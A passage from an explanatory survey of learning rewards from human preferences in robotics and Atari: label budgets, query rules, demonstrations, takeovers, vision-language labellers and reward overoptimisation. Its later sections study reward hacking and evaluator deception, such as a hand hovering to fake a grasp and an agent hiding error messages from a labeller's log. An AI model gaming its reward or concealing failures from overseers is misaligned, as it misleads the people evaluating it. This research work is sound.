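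| Stage of training | Labels | Labels per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 175 | – |
| 0 to 2 million steps | 175 | 88 |
| 2 to 6 million steps | 175 | 44 |
| 6 to 14 million steps | 175 | 22 |

Each stage of training is twice as long as the one before and uses the same number of labels. The total number of labels grows with the logarithm of T + 2 million, so it never levels off. The formula can be used to spread a fixed number of labels over a run of known length, but not to decide when to stop.

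On Atari the labelling rate fell more slowly, halving after about 5 million frames. The team also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, they had discarded the first 2,500, including all those from the untrained policy. This gave new labels enough weight to change the model, but the model lost the information from people's judgements of early behaviour.

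The shape of the schedule seems to matter little. In the B-Pref tests, Lee and colleagues compared a constant number of queries per session with a falling schedule, which doubled the size of the first batch, and a rising one, which halved it. Neither brought a big gain on most tasks, and a constant rate is easier to staff.

Timing may still matter. All three schedules continued to collect comparisons as the policy changed, unlike the Pong agent's single batch. PEBBLE's exploration before the first query may also reduce the effect of moving labels earlier or later.

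There is some evidence that it helps to keep asking for labels until late in training. On some of the harder tasks, QPA's agents at first learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once the labels ended. When Hu and colleagues supplied labels throughout training, a four-legged runner eventually outperformed the agent trained on the true reward. But they also raised the total number of labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from labelling later and how much from having more labels.

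Asking for more comparisons doesn't help if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, agents trained from preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games that need long exploration before anything good happens. More labels also didn't help on Hero, a third game of this kind. If labellers keep seeing the same failure, the agent needs a better way to explore before the project collects more labels.

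A simple precaution is to save perhaps a tenth of the labelling budget for comparing clips from the final policy, once it has stopped changing. If the reward model predicts these answers about as well as it predicts other held-out answers, there is little reason to continue. If it does much worse, the policy has moved to behaviour the labels don't cover, and stopping would repeat the mistake in Pong.

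### Planning to find informative behaviour

Every rule so far picks from clips the agent happened to produce. An agent can also go looking for behaviour that would make a good question. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, do this with a planner. The agent learns a model of how the environment responds to its actions, uses it to imagine the results of many action sequences, executes the first action of the best one and plans again. It scores each imagined sequence by

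$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(Q_H + \lambda_q u^q_H\big)$$

Here r̂ is the predicted reward at step t, and Q is the critic's estimate of the return after the last planned step, H. The u terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment's dynamics and the critic's estimate, and the λ terms set the weight of each. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted return of 9 and a total uncertainty of 4. If every weight is 0.5, the first plan scores 10.5 and the second scores 11, so the agent tries the second, less familiar behaviour.

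UBP2 also chooses its queries optimistically, favouring pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty about it. Once the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy. This seems wise, because optimism about an unfamiliar action is safe only while someone can still correct the reward model.

On ten Meta-World tasks with simulated labels, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1% over the whole of training. Meta-Reward-Net, the method that also adjusts the reward model through the critic, reached 61.6%. Nabail and colleagues then removed parts of UBP2 to see which ones mattered:

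| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the critic's estimate | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the dynamics | 69.8% |
| No optimistic choice of queries | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

The planner alone (last row) barely beat Meta-Reward-Net. Seeking out behaviour with an uncertain reward added almost nothing once the other parts were in place, even though this bonus is the most directly connected with preferences. Choosing the right queries and exploring the dynamics helped more. The versions with a part removed had only five runs per task, and results on single tasks varied a lot, so the small differences may be noise.

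A query rule that works on one task may not work on another. Choosing clips by entropy did well on the four-legged walker but gave an average success rate of 0.1% on a door-opening task. Near-identical pairs of clips are one possible reason for the low rate.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues studied a much smaller problem, in which a controller has to bring three spring-connected masses to rest. Their controller also plans ahead, but it knows the dynamics exactly and learns only the objective. A program, instead of a person, compared the trajectories and preferred the one that settled sooner, or the one with the smaller peak force if both took equally long.

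They started with 20 random comparisons and used the score described above to choose 20 more from a pool of 280. The resulting controller did about as well as one trained on all 300 comparisons, with the simulated person preferring it from 101 of 200 starting positions. A controller trained on 40 random comparisons did worse. A second strategy created new pairs by running the current controller against an older one from the same starting position. The simulated person preferred the controller trained this way to the 300-comparison controller from 98 of the 200 positions, but the strategy has no exploration term and can get stuck.

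The real saving is a little smaller than the drop from 300 labels to 40. After each new label, the researchers trained two versions of the controller and kept the one with the shorter worst-case settling time. A person would have had to compare the two versions to make that choice, adding 20 judgements for a total of 60. That would still be a fifth of the labels, though the test used a system with six state variables and no human error.

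### What theory says about the number of comparisons

A simple case shows why good questions can save so much. Suppose people judge a walker by

reward = w × speed + (1 − w) × height

and only the weight w, between 0 and 1, is unknown. If clip A is faster by 3 units and clip B is higher by 1, a consistent labeller picks A whenever w is above 0.25. Each answer therefore reveals on which side of some threshold w lies. A program that always puts the threshold in the middle of the remaining range halves that range with each answer, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth. With thresholds placed at random, the same precision takes about 2,000 answers on average.

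Reward learning for a robot lacks most of these advantages. The network has thousands of weights, the program can only show clips that the agent can produce, and a single wrong answer can rule out the half of the range that contains the true value. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, and at most about half a bit if 10% of answers are wrong.

For more complicated rewards, theorists often measure difficulty by the Eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest list of examples in which no example's value can be determined from the values of the earlier ones. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, it is about d. Pacchiano and colleagues proved guarantees in 2021 for learning from trajectory comparisons in tasks that are linear in this sense, and Chen and colleagues extended the approach in 2022 to any class of functions with a finite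 Eluder dimension.

Yang and colleagues argue that an agent can get by with fewer comparisons than it would take to learn the whole reward function. It only has to find the best policy, so it can ignore any region that no plausible best policy would visit. Their rule trains several critics, each on a different plausible reward model, and looks for two trajectories whose difference in value the critics dispute most:

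$$\big|\,(V_1(A) - V_2(A)) - (V_1(B) - V_2(B))\,\big|$$

If one critic values A at 8 and B at 6 while another values them at 5 and 7, the score is |3 − (−1)| = 4, and the critics disagree about which is better. If the second critic gives 5 and 3 instead, the score is zero. Both its values are 3 lower than the first critic's, but the two critics prefer A by the same margin, so asking would be pointless. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of queries then depends on the Eluder dimension of the optimal value functions, which is often much smaller than that of the reward functions.

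For UBP2, Nabail and colleagues instead bound the total regret, meaning the return lost over N episodes of interaction compared with the best policy. Apart from terms for how complicated the dynamics and reward are, and for errors in the critic, the bound grows with √N. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. But the result doesn't limit the number of comparisons people have to make. It also assumes that the planner always finds the best plan and that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, which those from small ensembles of neural networks may not be.

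Nobody can yet use these results to decide how many labels to collect, because the relevant dimension is hard to determine for a neural network and the bounds omit constants that could be large. The published experiments are a better starting point. They used several hundred comparisons for simulated locomotion, several thousand for an Atari game, and far fewer when the data already contained good behaviour.

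## Saving human time with demonstrations, corrections and automated labels

A labeller who answers every four seconds makes 900 comparisons an hour. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, and mistakes reduce that, so the total is consistent with the estimate of a few hundred bits per hour in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Even less of that information is useful at the start of training, when the policy is still random. People can tell an agent more by demonstrating the task or by taking over when it goes wrong. A vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text, can also make some of the comparisons for them.

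### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues used recordings of a human expert playing nine Atari games. Their protocol runs as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The policy plays, and a labeller compares clips from its play.
3. Optionally, a program pairs each of these clips with a random clip from the recordings and marks the recorded clip as better.
4. The reward model trains on all the labels so far.
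5. The policy trains on the recordings again, this time with rewards from the reward model, because part of the learning algorithm needs them.
6. The usual loop begins.

Step 3 takes no human time. The full schedule starts with 500 labelled pairs, which contain 1,000 clips, so the program adds 1,000 labels.

The recorded demonstrations also stay in the replay buffer for the whole run. An extra loss term pushes the critic's value for the expert's action above its value for every alternative by a fixed margin, so the policy never entirely stops imitating the expert.

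Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. On Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations also enabled agents to learn Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained on preferences alone had made no progress. A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, usually a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

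Adding preferences to imitation also helped. With about 1,000 comparisons, agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and outperformed human players on Pong and Enduro. But on Private Eye, preferences seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation, unless the program also added its automatic labels.

Demonstrations can mislead the agent when the expert plays badly. On Enduro the expert was relatively poor, and agents did better without the demonstrations. On Breakout, strong players dig a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce behind it. The expert never did this, and automatically labelling the demonstrations as better than the agent's clips lowered the agent's score. Such labels are usually correct while the agent still plays badly, but they can also train the reward model to reward the expert's style.

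The evidence that human time was halved comes mainly from experiments with simulated labels, and it counts only the labels, not the time spent recording games. Contractors also labelled clips for the version without step 3. Agents trained on their labels did about as well as those trained on simulated labels in most games, but clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to favour clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour to collect the reward. Demonstrations guided exploration more consistently than the labellers' encouragement did.

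### Turning takeovers into preferences

People training a real robot often have to stand next to it and take the controls before it breaks something. Each takeover contains a comparison, because the person rejected what the robot was about to do and chose another action.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, recorded these choices on a Franka robot arm. A person watched the arm and could override it at any time with a 3D mouse. For each overridden step, the program stored the person's action and the action that the policy had proposed. It then trained the policy with an extra loss:

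$$\text{loss} = \beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a - a_{\text{person}}\rVert - \lVert a - a_{\text{rejected}}\rVert\big)$$

Here a is the action the current policy would take in state s. Lowering the loss moves it towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The gate β(s) sets how strongly the preference counts. In states where nobody took over, training pushes the gate towards zero. In the others, its target depends on the critic:

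$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s,\,a_{\text{person}}) - Q(s,\,a))}}$$

As the policy catches up with the person, the gap in value shrinks and so does the gate, but the gate doesn't reach zero. The tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so apart from the entropy bonus the gap can hardly exceed 1 in either direction. The target therefore stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the person's choice keeps some influence even when the critic assigns the policy's action a much higher value.

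The success reward came from a classifier that recognised a finished task in the camera images. The takeovers supplemented this reward and did not replace it, and the person also provided a few demonstrations before training. Mo and colleagues then measured how often the arm succeeded with nobody intervening:

| Use of the takeovers | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
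| Imitation only (HG-DAgger) | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| Critic only, no task reward (HACO) | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| Critic, with task reward (modified PVP) | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| Ordinary experience for reinforcement learning (HIL-SERL) | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning (SILRI) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| Gated preferences (OHP-RL) | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The gain on the ball is large, but the sandbag result is nearly the same as SILRI's. On the bell, the success rate was only 34% with preferences but no reinforcement learning, and 76% with the gate fixed at 0.5.

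A second sandbag experiment is better evidence for treating takeovers as preferences. This time the person only steered the arm away from danger, instead of back towards a good path. SILRI fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL fell from 68% to 52%. Copying a takeover requires the person to show a good action, whereas treating it as a preference only requires the action to be better than the robot's.

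Mo and colleagues measure human effort by plotting how often the person intervened. The curves fall over training, and on the bell they stay below those of the other methods. The paper gives no total in minutes or takeovers, so the effort is hard to weigh against that of making a set number of ordinary comparisons.

#### When people take over too late

People take over late when they are distracted or wait to see whether the robot will recover. Late takeovers show an agent how to escape a crash, but not how to avoid the drift that led to it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect with a simulated humanoid and a simulated supervisor. With the same amount of expert data, agents that imitated prompt takeovers earned an average reward of 4,165, while those that imitated late ones earned 3,343.

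To fix this, they ask supervisors afterwards how late they took over, on a scale from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). They assume that people take over when recent errors add up to more than they currently tolerate. A clip that triggered a takeover at tolerance 3 must then be worse than one that passed without a takeover at tolerance 2, but a clip that triggered a takeover at tolerance 1 can't be ranked against one that passed at tolerance 3. They apply the usual logistic formula to the pairs that can be ranked.

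Human supervisors tested this on simulated cars. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a method that used at least as many ordinary comparisons as there were takeovers:

| | Pairs from takeovers | Ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance covered | 928 | 513 |
| Highway: runs ending in a crash or off the road | 34% | 83% |
| Roundabout: task completed | 72% | 65% |
| Intersection: task completed | 51% | 51% |

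Both methods also learned from the supervisors' driving, so the ordinary comparisons took extra human time, while the takeovers only needed a rating. The highway result came partly from additional unsupervised driving in which a program labelled the crashes. Without it, the cars covered 833 units and 50% of runs ended early, still much better than with ordinary comparisons. The ratings also helped. When the program used the tolerance supervisors were asked to aim for, instead of the one they reported, distance fell to 706.

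The moments before a takeover may also be evidence of what the person wants. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people gave a real robot arm. They made some preference pairs by ranking the corrected motion above the robot's plan, and others by assuming that each moment before the takeover was better than the next. The pairs from the correction were particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while those from before the takeover were better for predicting when the person would step in. Nobody has yet trained a policy on these pairs, so it is unclear whether they would reduce the number of corrections.

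### Letting a vision-language model compare

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human labeller with a vision-language model. The only human input is a sentence describing the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The program draws two images at random from the agent's experience and asks the model to describe each one and any difference in progress towards the goal. A second prompt includes that description and asks for a verdict: the first image, the second, or no difference. The program discards pairs without a verdict. The rest of the loop is PEBBLE with relabelling.

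On six of seven simulated tasks, all except folding cloth, the agents did as well as or better than agents trained on preferences from the true reward. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the hand-written reward also rewarded grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. Asking the model to score each image from 0 to 1 worked worse on every task. On the drawer task, most of the scores were probably zero, and the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere.

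These agents had a budget of up to 20,000 labels for each robot-arm task. A person answering every four seconds would need about 22 hours to provide that many. Wang and colleagues also made the task easy to see by moving the camera, starting the gripper close to the object and making the robot transparent so that it didn't block the view. With a real robot, software would have to remove the arm from each picture.

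A single image also shows no movement, so this method can't judge whether a robot walks smoothly or completes a backflip. *CoRe* (2026) instead has the model compare videos and adds the resulting reward to a formula that a vision-language model helped design. It reports better results than existing methods on simulated and real manipulation tasks.

#### The mistakes these models make

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, found two systematic errors when they started from the RL-VLM-F prompts. The model tended to favour one position, often the second image, whatever the images showed. It also attributed details of one image to the other. They largely removed both errors by telling the model to be cautious and to analyse each image separately before comparing them.

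The cautious model often declines to answer. To measure this, Wu and colleagues showed five vision-language models pairs of frames from successful demonstrations:

| Frames apart | No answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Like people, the models make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But the frames came from successful attempts, in which later frames generally show more progress. An agent's own attempts include partial successes and unusual failures, so accuracy on them could be lower.

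SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict the probability that the model will answer, and multiplies it by the expected information from the answer. In a test with a simulated labeller that made similar mistakes, this raised success at opening a drawer to 81%, compared with 21% for choosing the most uncertain pairs and 14% for choosing at random.

On six robot-arm tasks with a real vision-language model, SPEAR succeeded 88.9% of the time and RL-VLM-F 65.1%. Better questions explain only part of the gap, because SPEAR also starts with a rough reward function that the model writes as code, which gets the robot near the object before preferences start to guide it. PEBBLE succeeded only 51.4% of the time even though its answers came from the simulator's true reward, so wrong labels were probably not the main obstacle on these tasks.

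Automated labels don't necessarily save wall-clock time. On Wu and colleagues' hardware, each query took about 30 seconds, several times longer than the 2017 contractors needed. SPEAR took 9.1 hours and 960 queries to reach 30% success on the drawer task, while RL-VLM-F took 13.6 hours and 1,640 queries.

#### Ranking several images at once

One way to get more from each call is to ask for a ranking. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five images. They fitted the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image:

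$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}$$

If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest-scoring image ranks first with probability 0.67, and the second ranks above the third with probability 0.73. The probability of the full ranking is the product of the two, 0.49. With only two images, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of four images can provide up to log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a ranking of two.

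Success rates after 100,000 steps, averaged over five runs, were:

| | Calls to the model | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
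| Oracle baseline | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The standard errors reach about 20 percentage points, so the table doesn't establish that rankings work better than pairs. Katkuri and colleagues also split each ranking into pairs and used the ordinary loss. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant difference between this method and the Plackett-Luce version, so a project can try rankings without changing its reward-model code. The gap to the oracle on the door and the button is much larger than any difference between the formats.

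Choosing suitable tasks took several attempts, because the models were sensitive to the camera view and struggled with grasping. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in preliminary tests. But Wu and colleagues report that the same model worked on a real robot, so success depends heavily on the task, the prompts and the help with exploration.

#### On a real robot

In that experiment, a two-armed robot called Mobile ALOHA learned to use its left arm to open a drawer (after 720 comparisons), open a window (660) and push a ball (500). Wu and colleagues report when each policy converged, but not how often it then succeeded.

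The drawer task took 18,200 steps of about a second each, or more than five hours. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and someone had to put the drawer back by hand after each of the roughly 364 episodes. At four seconds per answer, a person could have made all 720 comparisons in 48 minutes. That is about two per episode, which they could have made while waiting for the next reset. Resetting the drawer automatically would have saved more human time than the automatic labels did.

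### Which signal to use

| | What it needs | What it saves | What bias it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Someone who can do the task with the agent's controls | Early exploration, and about half the labels on Atari | The expert's habits and limits |
| Takeovers | A supervisor who watches the robot and can control it | Separate labelling sessions, and some damage to the robot | Late reactions, and few labels where nobody steps in |
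| Vision-language model | A goal visible in images, and computing time | Most or all human labelling | Position bias, missed details, and a literal reading of the goal |

Demonstrations are the best choice when the agent never gets far enough to produce behaviour worth comparing, and a single good one may be enough. Takeovers make the most sense on hardware that needs a supervisor anyway. Neither helps with robots that nobody can steer, and such robots were one of the original reasons for using comparisons.

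Vision-language models suit tasks where a photograph shows the agent's progress, and they become more useful as the number of labels grows. They are harder to trust for style, comfort or safety. The tests described here checked the models' labels against a known reward or the order of frames in a demonstration, not against people's preferences. A project can make that comparison by having people label a few hundred of the same pairs, including clips from the latest policy. Showing the model each pair in both orders will also reveal any position bias, but doubles the number of calls.

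## How a policy exploits errors in its learned reward

Early in training, a policy that earns a higher learned return usually also earns a higher true return. Later, it may find behaviour that the reward model scores highly but that does nothing for the task. Overoptimisation means optimising the learned reward so far that true return falls. Many papers call this reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming and specification gaming among the related terms.

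A policy can exploit errors in its reward model without any malfunction in training, because the training algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly, and this includes behaviour that the reward model overrates. Errors that are rare in the labelled clips can therefore come to dominate what the agent does.

The error can start with the reward model or with the labeller. A reward model may give the wrong score to behaviour that a labeller would have judged correctly, usually because no labeller has seen anything like it. Alternatively, a clip may mislead the labeller, and the reward model then learns the labeller's mistake. New comparisons tend to correct the first kind of error, but they reinforce the second if the labeller is still misled. Showing a labeller some of the policy's highest-scoring clips helps tell the two apart. If the labeller rejects them, the error started with the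 reward model. If the labeller approves them and the robot still fails at the task, more labels of the same kind won't help.

### Misled labellers

OpenAI described the best-known case in 2017. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. The policy needed no notion of a labeller to learn this, because people preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and placing the hand there is easier than grasping. The team solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labellers estimate depth.

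Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse labellers who see only part of the scene. Such a labeller has to guess what happened from what is visible, and prefers the clip with the higher expected return under that guess. The reward model then learns how good behaviour *looks*. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{looks}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

J is the policy's true return, E⁺ is the average amount by which labellers overestimate its episodes, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate them.

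Suppose a successful grasp is worth 10 and a failure 0. A real attempt to grasp the object succeeds half the time, and failures are easy to see. When the hand appears to hold the object, the labeller is 80% sure that it does, and so values the image at 8. A hand hovering in front of the object produces the same image every time.

| | True return | E⁺ | E⁻ | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
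| Hovering | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Hovering scores much higher than trying to grasp the object, and it would still score higher with a more suspicious labeller. If the labeller thought that only one such picture in ten showed a real grasp, hovering would look worth 1 and trying would look worth 0.5. The labeller can tell hovering from a real grasp only with more information, such as a second camera or a view of the object being lifted.

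The equation also leads to the main theorem of Lang and colleagues, which compares the policy that looks best with the policy that is best, assuming that neither policy is best in both respects. The first looks better but has a lower true return, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, which they call deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ lower, which they call overjustification, or both. In overjustification, the agent gives up true return to make its good work more visible. For example, a robot might stop after every grasp to hold the object up to the camera. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a view that depends only on what happened, without random noise.

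The experiments use small software tasks with simulated labellers, not robots. In one, an agent installs drivers and can hide error messages from the log that the labeller reads. Suspicion does help there, because an honest installation can leave different evidence from a concealed failure. Standard preference learning failed to find the best policy in all four test cases. A version that knew exactly how the labeller interpreted the log found it in three, one of them by luck, according to the paper. Nobody knows a real labeller's beliefs that precisely, so these results are stronger evidence that the problem exists than that it can be solved this way.

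Labellers can also reward the wrong thing even when they see everything. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, contractors who labelled Pong and Breakout gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could then sometimes gain by letting the ball past and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The contractors labelled new clips throughout training, but their labels couldn't correct the behaviour because it followed from what they were rewarding.

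### What happened when the reward model stopped learning

The clearest evidence in control about errors that a labeller would catch comes from an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in the same paper. They first trained agents on nine Atari games in the usual loop, with demonstrations and 6,800 queries answered by a simulated teacher. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

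New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained in the loop, although a finished model ought to be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and their learned return rose while their game score fell sharply.

The paper shows what the agents did instead only in videos, but its appendix offers an explanation. The learned rewards matched the true ones well when added up over 1,000 steps, but less well over 25. The model could roughly identify which stretches of play were good, but not the exact moment that earned the points. If it gives some reward for the last few steps before the agent picks up a key, for instance, an agent could collect that reward indefinitely by stepping towards the key and back again. The original policy would have gone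 on to take the key, so the mistimed reward did no harm in its clips.

When the reward model keeps training on new comparisons, any exploit of its errors soon appears in the clips sent for comparison, and annotators rate those clips lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Even with continued updates, the true score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. A run that ended during such a drop would produce a policy that performs badly despite its high learned return.

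The evidence is limited because the published curves show only one run per game. Rewards are also hard to find by exploration in the three worst-affected games, so a new agent may have had trouble exploring them. But poor exploration alone would not explain why the learned return kept rising. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* calls this kind of breakdown a relearning failure, and a later section describes how to use it as a test.

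### High accuracy and the wrong reward

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave their reward models far better data than most projects can collect. In their main experiment, each model trained on 52,326 comparisons, labelled without error using the true reward, and its inputs contained everything needed to compute that reward.

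To get varied behaviour, they ran an expert policy and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. Comparing each of 324 trajectories with every other gives 52,326 pairs, so the data are less varied than the number suggests. For testing, they used 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs:

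| | Reacher | Feeding a person | Scratching an itch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| **Policy trained on learned reward** | | | |
| Learned return | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| True return | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| Success | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| **Policy trained on true reward** | | | |
| Learned return | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
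| Success | 83% | 99% | 97% |

In every task, the bad policy has a higher return under the learned reward than the good one. The training algorithm therefore worked, and the fault was in the learned reward. Anyone with a recording of good behaviour can run the same check by comparing the recording's return under the learned reward with the trained policy's.

The check can also show that the reward model is not at fault. On Half-Cheetah, with the same number of comparisons, the good policy had a learned return of 816, while the policy trained on the learned reward had only 191. The reward model had ranked the two policies correctly, but the policy algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

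#### Where the errors came from

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast instead of moving its tip to the target. In the training data, high joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per unit of speed. If speeds in the training data stay below 5, it adds at most 0.5 and rarely changes which trajectory is preferred. At a speed of 100, it adds 10, which can outweigh the rest of the predicted reward. The test comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training data, so they contained no such spinning.

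The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data. It scored the folded arm higher only when the arm was also spinning.

Reacher's true reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the motor commands, not on joint speed. Tien and colleagues call irrelevant inputs like joint speed distractors, and removing them drastically improved performance on Reacher. Removing distractors didn't help with the feeding task, where the model had learned the wrong relationship between a relevant input and the reward. Nearly all training trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward moving the spoon further back, and the robot moved it past the mouth towards the back of the person's head.

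Leaving relevant inputs out of the reward model can also make the policy fail. When the reward model could not observe the food in a feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either, so the failure came from the reward model's missing input. In robotics, labellers and the reward model can easily have different information, because labellers often watch video while the reward model receives joint positions. Before collecting labels, a team should check that the reward model's inputs include everything the labelling instructions mention.

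The scratching task shows that having the right inputs may still not be enough. Scratching requires contact, movement from the previous contact point and limited force, all at once. More data, larger networks and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that could scratch. Adding an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had happened sharply improved performance.

In one set of tests, the simulated teacher sometimes chose the worse of two similar trajectories, which mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. The resulting policies did far worse than policies trained with perfect labels, even though test accuracy was at least as high.

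All these reward models were trained on a fixed set of comparisons. In a working loop, the spinning arm would have appeared in the next batch of clips, and a labeller would probably have rejected it. The results are evidence against ending the collection of comparisons too early and against trusting held-out accuracy, more than against the full loop.

#### When a wrong reward does no harm

A reward model can also rely on the wrong feature without ruining the policy. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models on the true reward for each step, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. In a small grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block. The model learned to give 1 whenever no goal block was visible, because an agent standing on the block hides it. When they deleted the block from the image, the model still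 gave a reward close to 1.

They then used the model in a world with two goal blocks. Its outputs were badly off, but the policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They point out that the rule would fail catastrophically in a world where the agent could make the goals disappear without reaching them. The damage depends on whether the policy can control the misleading feature. The Reacher arm could spin as fast as its motors allowed, whereas the grid-world agent could remove a goal only by covering it.

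### Why low error on the training data is not enough

Suppose a walker has two kinds of behaviour. Steady walking makes up 99.9% of the training data, and the reward model scores it correctly. Flailing makes up the other 0.1%, and the model overrates it:

| | Share of data | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Flailing | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

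Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 1 per step for walking but predicts 2 for flailing, whose true reward is −1. If flailing makes up 0.1% of the steps in the test data, the average error is 0.001 × 3 = 0.003, which looks excellent. But a policy trained on this reward will flail all the time, because flailing has the higher predicted reward. It will truly earn −1 per step, 2 less than it would by walking.

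Held-out comparisons would hardly reveal the problem. If one clip in a thousand shows flailing, about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a clip, so the model could get every one of those pairs wrong and still be 99.8% accurate. A set of 700 comparisons would include only one or two such pairs.

The ratio ν/μ from the section on choosing clips, which compares how often a policy produces some behaviour with how often it occurs in the data, explains what went wrong. Let C(π) be the largest value of this ratio for policy π, and ε the average error on the training data. The learned reward can then misjudge the policy by at most ε × C(π) per step. It might underrate the best policy π* by that much and overrate the trained policy π̂, so

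$$\text{loss per step} \le \varepsilon\,\big(C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi)\big)$$

For walking, C is about 1. For constant flailing, it is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The bound is therefore about 0.003 × 1,001 = 3, and the actual loss was 2. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 per step, the average error would have to be below 0.0001, a thirtieth of what it was. If flailing never occurred in the data, the model could give it any score even if the average error were exactly zero.

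Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if the data cover every behaviour, a low enough error in the learned reward on those data guarantees that the optimised policy loses little true reward. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow the optimised policy to be bad.

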